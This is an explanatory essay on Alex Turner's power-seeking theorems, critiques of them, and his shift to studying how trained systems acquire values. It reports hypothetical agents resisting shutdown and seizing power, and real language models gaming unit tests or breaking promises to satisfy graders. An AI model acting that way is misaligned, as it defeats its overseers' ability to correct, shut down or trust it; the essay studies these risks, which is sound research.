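# Alex Turner's move from power-seeking theorems to the study of learned values, 2022

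## What Turner's power-seeking theorems prove

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he began working in 2018 on a way to limit the side effects of AI systems, and in 2019 on theorems about when an agent does best by gaining power. In early 2022 he moved from the theorems to studying how learning systems, starting with humans, come to value particular things.

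The side-effects method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), rewards an agent for its task and subtracts a penalty whenever the agent changes its ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals. It worked in small simulated worlds even though the random goals carried no information about what the designers wanted. Turner said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he wrote his first paper on power to find out why it worked.

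Turner set out to formalise an older idea called instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate steps help with many different goals. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually find it useful to keep running, to have resources and to keep its choices open. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made this point informally in 2008 and 2012. If it holds for advanced AI, a system with a harmless-sounding goal might resist shutdown. Sceptics replied that people with this worry were projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published at NeurIPS in 2021, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to derive the tendency from the structure of the agent's environment alone, without appealing to human psychology.

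The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Only the next step matters when γ is near 0, but the far future matters almost as much as the present as γ approaches 1. The optimal policy represents the "highly intelligent agent" of the informal argument.

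### The measure of power

Turner and his co-authors adopt a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each reward function R plays the part of a goal, and the best total reward obtainable from a state shows how well the agent could achieve that goal from there. Averaging over many reward functions gives the measure they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

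Here s is the agent's current state and V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the result. A reward of 1 on every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and multiplying by the factor brings that total back to 1. POWER is therefore a kind of average reward per step, from the next step on, for an agent that acts optimally.

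The paper's example assumes that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and compares three places the agent might be.

An agent at a dead end can only stay where it is. It collects that state's reward forever, and the average of a single reward draw is 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2.

If the agent now has two lasting options, staying where it is or moving to a neighbouring state and staying there, it will settle in the state with the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

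An intermediate case is a state where the agent can stay or move to a neighbour that always sends it straight back. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent does best by alternating between the two states; otherwise it should stay. On odd-numbered steps it therefore gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3, and on even-numbered steps it gets the original state's reward, which averages 1/2. Discounting weights these two streams in the ratio 1 to γ, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 1/2 that is about 0.61, and the ranking of the states matches intuition.

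The result also depends on drawing rewards uniformly. If the distribution puts all the reward on the dead end, that state has the greatest POWER of any. An argument about AI systems whose goals nobody knows in advance cannot depend on one convenient distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. Swapping which states get which rewards, in every possible way, produces a set of functions called an orbit. For a function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to all others, the orbit contains one such function for each state. A claim such as "going right is better than going left" counts as true for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many members as the opposite claim does.

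The proof pairs each reward function that favors going left with one that favors going right. Suppose every option the agent has after going left matches a different option it has after going right, and going right also offers further options. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their matches on the right produces a function that makes right strictly better. No two functions that favor left are paired with the same function, so the functions that favor left can never outnumber those that favor right.

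"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, since it means only that at least as many reward functions favor the option-rich side as favor the other. It is stronger in one respect, because this holds within the orbit of every reward function.

This leads to the paper's best-known result, that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Modellers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, one that the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over the long run. For any single state where the agent could stay, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Since the agent can't leave a terminal state, it tends to avoid entering one. In the video game Pac-Man, if the usual score is replaced with arbitrary rewards, most reward functions still make it optimal not to walk into the ghost.

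An action that leads to a state with greater POWER is not always more likely to be optimal, so none of this is true by definition. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which the agent can reach three final states, and another leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which it can reach only two of the three. The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the best final state is usually one of those two, and going through the first state to reach it is a detour.

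The paper's step from shutdown to resources is only a conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner and his co-authors state outright that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their results cover exactly optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully, and learned policies are rarely exactly optimal.

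### From optimality to retargetability

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, his doctoral adviser and a co-author of the first paper, dropped the optimality assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They returned to Pac-Man and simplified it to three final outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. The agent assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in one of six possible orders.

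| Death | Cherry | Apple | A maximiser picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Of the six ways to rank death, the cherry and the apple, two put death first and four favour survival. For each utility function that ranks death highest, swapping death's utility with the cherry's gives one function that favours survival, and swapping it with the apple's gives another.

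This count depends very little on the agent picking the best outcome. If it picks the worst, the split is the same, because death has the lowest utility in two rows of the table and a fruit has it in the other four. If it picks one of the three outcomes at random, it survives two times in three under every row. The argument relies on being able to redirect the choice from death to something else by changing the parameters of the decision procedure. Turner and Tadepalli call this retargetability. In its simple form, a procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if one rearrangement of its parameters turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B. If there are n such rearrangements, and no two ever produce the same setting, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. In the Pac-Man table, n is 2. The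 first paper had left open whether having many rearrangements makes the tendency stronger, and this theorem shows that it does.

The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always picks death, whatever its parameters. Swapping utilities never changes its choice, so there is nothing to count. The same is true of a procedure that always picks the cherry, which is harmless to Pac-Man, but neither procedure is useful to anyone who wants to give it a new task. The theorem matters for AI because people want systems that they can point at many tasks, and such systems are retargetable almost by definition.

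Turner and Tadepalli work this through for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change of reward can make it train a policy that leaves, and in this respect it is not retargetable. An algorithm that explores three rooms further can reach a sword. If the reward is a fixed sum for each kind of item held at the end, and the trained agent stays in the first room with its key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values then makes training produce an agent that leaves. They conclude that better algorithms are more retargetable because they explore more, and that power-seeking tendencies should therefore grow with capability. They label this as speculation, and for real-world systems it was, but it explains why weak agents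 showed no such tendency without implying that strong ones would lack it too.

Turner drew large conclusions from the two papers at the time. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), completed that May, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. He also estimated about a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

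### Counting goals and training them

The theorems count goals but don't describe which goals a training process produces. Weighting each member of an orbit equally is a choice about how to count. Some members may be more likely than others to end up as the specified reward, as the first paper acknowledges in a footnote, because designers try to pick good ones.

There is also a gap between the reward function that designers specify and what the trained system ends up pursuing. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals, when reward modifies the network during training and need not become the network's goal. Turner later criticised the papers himself. If the distribution of trained goals is far from even across an orbit, a majority within the orbit is little evidence about the systems people build.

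Krakovna and Kramar (2023), two researchers at DeepMind, made the most direct attempt to close the gap. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* begins with the training-compatible goal set, which contains all reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit the agent's behaviour in training, and an agent that has learned the second will run past a coin placed elsewhere.

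They then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or do something else. The agent never visited the states ahead during training, so any rearrangement of their rewards gives a goal that still fits the training record. Suppose one such goal makes shutdown optimal. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return repeatedly to certain other states. If γ is high enough, the discounted visits to such a state add up to more than one, so shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than that state's. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent does better by collecting the high reward repeatedly than by shutting down. If there are n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when n is nine.

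This is progress, because the count now includes only goals compatible with training. But the result requires strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list: the agent learns a goal, that goal is chosen uniformly at random from the compatible set, the state and action spaces are finite, rewards are never negative, γ is high, and no training state can be reached from the new situation. The result depends most on the uniform choice. Training procedures favour some solutions over others even when all of them fit the training record equally well. A preference for goals that extend familiar behaviour to new states could eliminate the majority or enlarge it, and the proof doesn't establish which.

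### The philosophers' objections and a qualified defence

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against relying on these theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help with many goals. The second is that many agents will pursue power, which does not follow from the first because agents have several goals at once: money would serve most of Thorstad's purposes, but he still would not rob a bank. The third, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Results about avoiding shutdown do not establish this third claim. They concern whether people could stop an agent that already intended to disempower them, and only the first paper's conjecture connects them to seizing resources.

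His most ingenious objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. Every state in Dreamland is one step from every other, and there is no exit. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. A defender could accept this, but then the danger has an easy fix, which is to tell the agents about Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that any sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike. This second reply is sensible, but it means the number of states no longer matters, and that number was the whole reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. The result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, which the theorems take as given.

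The deepest objection is that the theorems count permutations of an agent's values, but an agent acts on the values it has. The count matters only if an agent content to shut down could easily have had the rearranged values instead. Thorstad denies this with an example in which he meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. The swapped values are mathematically possible, but it is no accident that he lacks them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but makes him no more likely to commit one. An AI system with a reasonable capacity to learn values, trained on reasonable data, would be in a similar position. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the critique, makes the related point that we want to know what will happen given the choices people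 make when they build these systems, not what would happen if they exercised no judgement.

This is right about the theorems taken alone, but it does not show that trained values will be good. The old lady example works because upbringing covers such cases thoroughly. Krakovna and Kramar consider the opposite extreme, where training fixed nothing about the states ahead. Thorstad's evidence that real systems are closer to the old lady example includes GPT-4o's reply, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, that it would not. This answer is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do if it had the opportunity.

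Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) answers the earlier critique with a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and notes that the existing theorems assume either particular kinds of goals or particular kinds of environments. He drops both assumptions and works with finite decision trees, where a position's value depends on which probability distributions over final outcomes the agent can bring about from it. He models total ignorance about the agent's goals as a randomly generated utility function, assuming that every rearrangement of utilities is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out beforehand, and that the agent is almost surely not indifferent between all outcomes.

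If one position offers everything another offers and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. In Turner's kind of comparison, the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, so the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always strictly more likely. Tarsney proves that it is strictly more likely whenever the copy lies entirely inside the larger set, away from the edges, and notes that somewhat weaker conditions would also be enough.

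Tarsney also proves a limit on all such arguments. No complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 while the rest stay at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and nine worth 1, prefers the first option, which has an expected value of 1 compared with 11/12 for the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, prefers the second, which has an expected value of 1/4 compared with 1/9 for the first. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict the choice, so predicting it requires knowing something about where the agent's goals came from.

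The exception is an agent with a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Such an agent can do no better by its own standards than to have absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The convergence argument is therefore most predictive for a system that could plausibly overpower everyone else. It is much less predictive for one among many rivals in a world like the present one, where a bid for power is risky and rules out other good options. Power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends ordering pizza would each give way to any of the others, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be random or close to it, and he leaves open the possibility that training will reliably produce systems with no inclination to seek power.

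## Why Turner left the theorems in 2022

Turner's own main complaint about his theorems came to be the gap between the reward designers specify and the goal a trained system acquires, but only after he had started other work. He dates his work on shard theory, the account of learned values he developed with Quintin Pope, to February through December 2022, while his work on AUP and power-seeking continued until June. So when he completed his dissertation on power-seeking AI in May, he had already spent about three months on a different approach.

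The main evidence from the time is *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, which Turner posted in mid-2022, between his doctorate and a postdoc at Berkeley, on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. He had voiced some of his doubts earlier. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he called objective maximisation an unnatural frame for producing the properties people want from a powerful AI, and said this view drew on the theorems. He worried then that maximisers were the wrong thing to build because they tend to seek power. In 2022 he came to doubt that ordinary training produces maximisers.

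### Pope's question

Pope came to Turner in early 2022 with what he described as a new paradigm for alignment. It grew out of questions such as why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves. Wireheading means acting directly on one's own reward signal instead of on the things the signal is supposed to track, such as by putting an electrode in the brain's reward circuitry. Neuroscientists know about that circuitry and leave it alone. People want a future AI to show the same restraint once it understands its own training.

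Evolution does not obviously explain why people avoid wireheading. Psychoactive drugs and masturbation existed in the ancestral environment but electrodes did not, so natural selection could not have selected against wireheading specifically. It might have given people a general aversion to manipulating their own reward, which also covers electrodes. In that case, evolution produced an alignment method that generalises very well, and somebody should work out how. Otherwise, the explanation must lie in how people come to value things during their lives.

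One commenter on the post suggested a more mundane answer, that people are cautious because each has only one brain and can't see what they would become. A digital agent could copy itself and try the change on the copy. If so, human restraint depends on circumstances that an AI would not share, and Pope's question doesn't rule this out.

Within a few days Turner noticed that he already expected, intuitively, that Pope was broadly right. He had been stopping himself from thinking so because believing that alignment was solvable felt insufficiently sceptical. He also expected to grow more optimistic as he learned more, which suggested inconsistency, because someone who expects the evidence to raise their confidence should raise it now. Turner did, and gave about a 5 per cent chance that this was "a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment".

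Turner gave the theory about a 5 per cent chance of offering a quick way to solve a problem that he thought would probably be fatal to humanity. Otherwise, he expected to look a little silly. Those odds were a good reason to publicise the theory, though not to believe it, and would still be if 5 per cent were several times too high. This reasoning leaves out the time other researchers might spend on a wrong lead, but they would lose little if they could drop the idea quickly.

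### What he regretted

Turner thought he had spent his doctorate on comfortable problems. In the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, advised him to put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner found the idea unpleasant, told himself he should read more papers first, and went back to clearly bounded work because "it felt good to knock out new theorems". He later wished he had stopped working on power-seeking and on impact measures such as AUP much earlier.

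He also thought he had deferred too much. When a respected researcher wrote something confusing, he blamed himself for not understanding it. He studied analysis and topology partly to catch up with people like Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, and he tried to write in a way that left no opening for criticism. He had also hidden from himself how little he expected of existing approaches. He noticed this when Pope's ideas made him more hopeful about alignment but gloomier about every older proposal, even though they seemed to contain no specific objection to any of them. He suspected that a new source of hope had made it safe to admit that he had little hope for the others. In the comments, he added that he had also become gloomier because he had begun to see that the usual way of dividing the problem, into finding a safe objective and then getting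 an AI to adopt it, was a poor one.

Unlike these habits, Turner's explanation of why AUP is "pointless for AGI alignment" gives other people a reason to drop the research. Asked about the phrase by a reader, he replied off the cuff that AUP, like any scheme for designing rewards, depends on knowing how a schedule of rewards turns into structures inside a trained network. Designers can penalize an agent whenever it breaks a vase, but they would still need to know whether this produces a system that reliably avoids breaking vases and cares about not becoming one that does. Anyone who knew how to produce such a system could probably aim for something better than an agent with limited impact. Turner also expected impact penalties to make systems less competitive. Another commenter objected that an AUP term would make some real systems safer, and that a tool need not solve every problem to be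 worth having. That is a fair objection to the word "pointless", but without an account of how reward shapes cognition, researchers can only find out by experiment which systems AUP would make safer.

Victoria Krakovna, who later wrote the paper on trained agents with Kramar, agreed in the comments that impact measures were not very useful for alignment and said that she had moved on too. She asked why Turner wished he had left power-seeking sooner. He replied that the research was better than nothing, but he doubted that people would one day say alignment might have gone unsolved without it. Krakovna found that plausible, since researchers might build on his formalism to design systems without power-seeking incentives, or with such tendencies limited to a safe set of options. She also often pointed machine learning researchers at DeepMind to the NeurIPS paper when she explained instrumental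 convergence, as it suited them much better than Omohundro's informal essay.

Few papers would meet the standard in Turner's thought experiment, and he partly conceded this in an edit, noting that it is easy to diminish research by reframing it. Krakovna's point about persuasion is harder to dismiss. The paper's persuasiveness is also what Turner later regretted, because a paper does harm if it persuades reinforcement learning researchers of the wrong thing.

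Another reader regarded what Turner saw as mistakes as normal doctoral progress. When a paper confuses a beginner, the error is usually the beginner's, so it makes sense to defer at first and less later. To this reader, it looked like a success that Turner had carefully built up credibility and then used it to back an unlikely idea after only a few days' thought. The argument is convincing about the deference but less so about the comfortable problems, since Turner had received Filan's advice three years earlier and avoided it.

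Turner told a different commenter that his actions had been fine but his reasons had not. He had studied mathematics to be like Yudkowsky, and praise from people on LessWrong strengthened both the studying and that wish. His explanation used the theory of reward he published that July.

### Reward as an update

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A person who optimised reward would choose the reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. The agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above other things. He also argued that designers should not read a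 reward function as a statement of how good outcomes are, because the effect of reward is to change the network.

The update rule of REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind he had in mind, makes this concrete:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in state s, α is a fixed learning rate, and G is the total reward that followed the action. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. G scales the step in that direction, and a negative G reverses it. The rule doesn't require the network to receive G as an input or to represent it. Turner later compared reward to a learning rate that varies from one data point to the next.

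Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At first the network is processing things like trash and bins when the reward arrives, so the updates strengthen its tendency to recognise trash and put it away. Later the robot understands that the button changes its own network. It could seize the button, but it declines because pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is, which is a bad result by its present standards. Turner gives the same answer for humans, who learn to care about things like dogs and would no longer act on those values if they wireheaded.

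This argument relies on the instrumental convergence claim that most goals give an agent a reason to protect them from change. Pope remarked that the AI would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from updating its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. So even if Turner is right about wireheading, the worry about power-seeking remains.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. This holds only while the two coincide. Turner saw that a broad curriculum might favour reward-seeking,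 because training on both mazes and sonnets would reinforce thoughts about reward in both contexts, but would reinforce the narrow skills for each task only in that task's context. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Leading AI systems now start from pretrained language models and are trained on a broad curriculum.

Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the reward-maximising policy also do not show that real training will produce that policy, because they need conditions that real training doesn't meet. Value iteration converges by repeatedly passing value estimates back from each state to its neighbours, so a huge reward on the other side of the world eventually draws the agent there. But the proofs require the agent to try every action, and a real-world agent that did so even once would soon destroy itself.

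In 2022 Turner wrote that the key lessons applied to reinforcement learning in general, although the choice of algorithm would affect which values developed. He narrowed the claim in September 2023, adding a note that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. These adjust the policy directly and do not build a model of the world to plan with. The narrower claim excludes an important case, since an agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the highest is close to a reward optimiser by design. It also has a gap, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans internally, and the planning might aim at reward.

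One commenter suggested that the dispute was partly about wording, since a training algorithm does search for policies that get high reward, whatever goals those policies end up with. Turner replied with an example of someone making the mistake: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who by Turner's account told an alignment workshop that trained policies would by default maximise reward outside the situations they had encountered in training.

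### What happened to the theorems

Predicting from the shutdown result that a trained AI will resist being switched off requires assuming that training on a reward function produces a policy that stays close to optimal for that function in unfamiliar situations. If Turner is right about reward, there is no general reason to expect this. A robot that has learned to care about trash may decline to press the button even when pressing it would give the highest reward available. Whether it resists being switched off also depends on what it learned in training, which counting reward functions can't establish.

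The second paper is less affected. In Turner and Tadepalli's argument, people retarget the training process, so different rewards must train different behaviour, but the trained system doesn't have to want reward. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change that person's priorities. A forecast would still require evidence that swapping rewards turns a system that accepts shutdown into one that resists it, and their video-game examples can't provide that.

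Turner judged the theorems more harshly over the next two years. In mid-2022 he regretted the time he had spent on them but listed both papers among the things he was proud of. He later said that the papers mislead people. The second paper's footnote about its loose use of "reward function" cites the July post, so he added the footnote after he had changed his mind. He also added disclaimers to the first paper. In the conference abstract, Turner and colleagues had described speculation that agents would seek power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them". A later version has "their objectives", which no longer assumes that the agent's goals are the ones people specified.

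He did not post about the sequel on LessWrong until February 2023. By then he was much more excited about shard theory, and whenever he imagined sharing his and Tadepalli's results, he felt that it would "just make it worse", because he thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided. He wrote that the first paper made the mistake about reward "super strongly" and the sequel less so. But he still considered the sequel informative about agents that make decisions based on outcomes, and better than the first paper for explaining the risk to machine learning researchers.

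In May 2023 Turner added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his 2019 post introducing the first theorems. He called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment", and he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his later view of reward. In October 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper to stop it misleading people into using optimal policies to forecast what reinforcement learning produces.

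### Do trained language models pursue reward?

Language models trained with reinforcement learning often cheat. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, sometimes exploited unit tests instead of writing working code. Olli Järviniemi, who had ranked *Reward is not the optimization target* among the best posts of its year, cited this in a comment on the post as a real-life example of reward-seeking. Turner disagrees. Commenting on OpenAI's results with reasoning models, he said that the model was optimising for things like passing the tests. In December 2025 he said that his 2022 claim was only about pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, not about finding an unintended way to score well. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1 per cent of trials.

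*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) divides the behaviour differently. In one case, training reinforces undesirable behaviour because a flawed reward function scores it highly. In the other, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. The two often coincide, but neither shows whether the model cares about reward. A coding model that games its tests may care about reward, or it may have learned a narrow habit.

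The best test so far comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and measured whether behaviour followed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks implying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents implying the reverse. The two preferences have to conflict because a model that merely learned that graders like comprehensions might use them on the assumption that users like them too. The grader gap is how often the first copy writes comprehensions minus how often the second does. A large positive gap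 means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

The researchers applied this to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap trended upwards over the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. They then used documents about whether graders reward honesty or finishing the task by any means. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. Whether the model kept this promise depended far more on its beliefs about the grader late in training than early in training. As a check, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

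These results count against Turner's expectation that there was no strong reason to focus on reward optimisers, at least for language models. Reinforcement learning made o3 more inclined to do what it believed would earn reward, even against the wishes of users and developers. The results don't refute his narrower claim, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. The results also support his point that reward does not become the goal by definition. The tendency was much weaker in the early checkpoints, and a second reward-hacking model from Redwood, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less than the first.

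Turner had already changed his view somewhat by December 2025. He gave up his argument that an agent learns to value other things before it knows what reward is. Language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He also suspected that models learn from their training text that clever AIs pursue reward, and then behave that way. He still predicted that standard training would not by itself produce a true reward optimiser. To meet his test for one, a model must choose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied settings, and try to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 checkpoints do not meet that standard, because they changed their answers to suit the grader but did not tamper with it.

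Even if a model's goal were to get reward, the theorems still would not predict its behavior. Whether it resisted shutdown would depend on what it believed about how to get reward. Once people know a model's goal, the number of other goals it might have had is irrelevant.

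## The argument that the genome cannot specify most human values

Pope's question about wireheading left open whether evolution had given people a general aversion to it. In July 2022, Turner argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that evolution could not have built in such an aversion directly, and that the same is true of most of what people value. He wrote that he would not have had the idea without his discussions with Pope.

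### From trees to death

The argument starts with engineers who want an AI to value trees for their own sake. The AI will learn a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions, that includes a concept of "tree" much like the human one. The engineers might try to write a utility function that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are, but they have to write it before training, when nobody can tell which circuits will hold the concept or how they will encode it. Turner calls these unknown details inaccessible information.

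He then applies the same reasoning to the brain. The human world model is probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections, as an untrained artificial network does. If so, a person's concept of death forms during life, and genes could not determine in advance where it will be stored or how it will be encoded. Even the location of the broad area that processes language varies from person to person. So the genome cannot contain instructions for a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, and people who fear death must have acquired that fear in some other way.

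The premise that the cortex learns from scratch allows for some innate structure. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose work Turner cites, holds that the cortex's large-scale wiring is mostly or entirely innate and that only the local connections start out random. Genes can therefore bias a region towards learning certain kinds of pattern, but the region still has to learn them. Turner also notes that concepts could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex did not learn from scratch.

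His argument depends on where concepts are in the brain, not on how little information the genome holds. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that the genome's capacity is orders of magnitude too small to specify the wiring of an arbitrary brain circuit. Yet animals are born with extensive abilities, so compact rules must be able to generate the circuits behind them. The genome's size alone therefore would not rule out an innate fear of death.

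### What "directly specify" means

Turner uses "direct specification" to mean that the genome lays down a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about, say, death, and not otherwise. To directly specify the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it, the genome would have to lay down a circuit that fires in such situations and influences the decision. Turner does not count it as direct specification if genes set up the brain's broad wiring, learning rules and rewards, and a brain built this way ends up committing the fallacy.

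By this standard, he thinks the genome cannot specify circuits that detect higher-status people, or that detect whether a person is thinking about family, seeking power, cheating on a partner or tampering with their own reward. He thinks it also cannot specify the ability to keep one's values when one's picture of the world changes. For example, people who learn that animals are made of cells still love their dogs, but no gene could contain a procedure for recognising and handling that change.

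The senses are different because the genome fixes the location of the nerve cells that carry signals out of the retina. Genes could wire a detector for cute faces to those cells and have it trigger reward. Turner concluded that genes hardcode relatively simple things: the learning architecture, some reward circuits and the settings that govern learning in each brain region. He meant simple compared with a detector for high status, just as the code for a machine learning experiment is simple compared with the network it trains.

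One commenter objected that if human brains reliably converge on some algorithm, then the genome has in effect specified it. Turner agreed that genes can make traits appear reliably, but he still distinguished this from specifying them directly. Human visual cortex reliably develops edge detectors, and artificial vision networks reliably develop curve detectors that no programmer wrote. He wished he had made this distinction more explicit in the post. The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that the post's strong wording would mislead people, since they differ on what counts as direct specification.

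The definition makes the claim much narrower than the title suggests. Pope wrote that he and Turner were not arguing for an extreme blank-slate view, and that genes can clearly make people more or less inclined to seek power. They wanted to know how genes do this without access to the learned concept of power, because AI designers face the same obstacle and might be able to copy the method.

### Milk-fed puppies and people blind from birth

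Turner recounts in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that while reading about Pavlov, he came across the claim that salivating at the sight of food is hardwired in dogs rather than learned. He doubted this because it seemed to require a food classifier in the dog's genes, and after about eight minutes of searching he found a passage from Pavlov's original lectures. A Dr Zitovich had taken several young puppies from their mother and fed them only milk. When they were a few months old, he made openings in their salivary ducts to measure the flow. He then showed them bread or meat, and they produced no saliva.

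Dogs are not born salivating at the sight of bread or meat. But a reader whose new puppy had taken a while to work out that kibble was food pointed out that the salivation response might still be innate, and become attached to whatever food classifier the dog learns later. Zitovich's puppies did not know that bread was food, so their behaviour cannot show whether dogs also have to learn to salivate at things they already recognise as food.

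Someone replying in the thread rejected the idea of an innate "food neuron", arguing that a neuron is about food only because of how it connects to the rest of the dog's mind. But they accepted that genes could probably build a circuit that learns to predict salivation, since the dog's own salivation provides the right answer each time. This is a large concession, because such a predictor would connect a learned concept to an innate response without any gene having to locate the concept.

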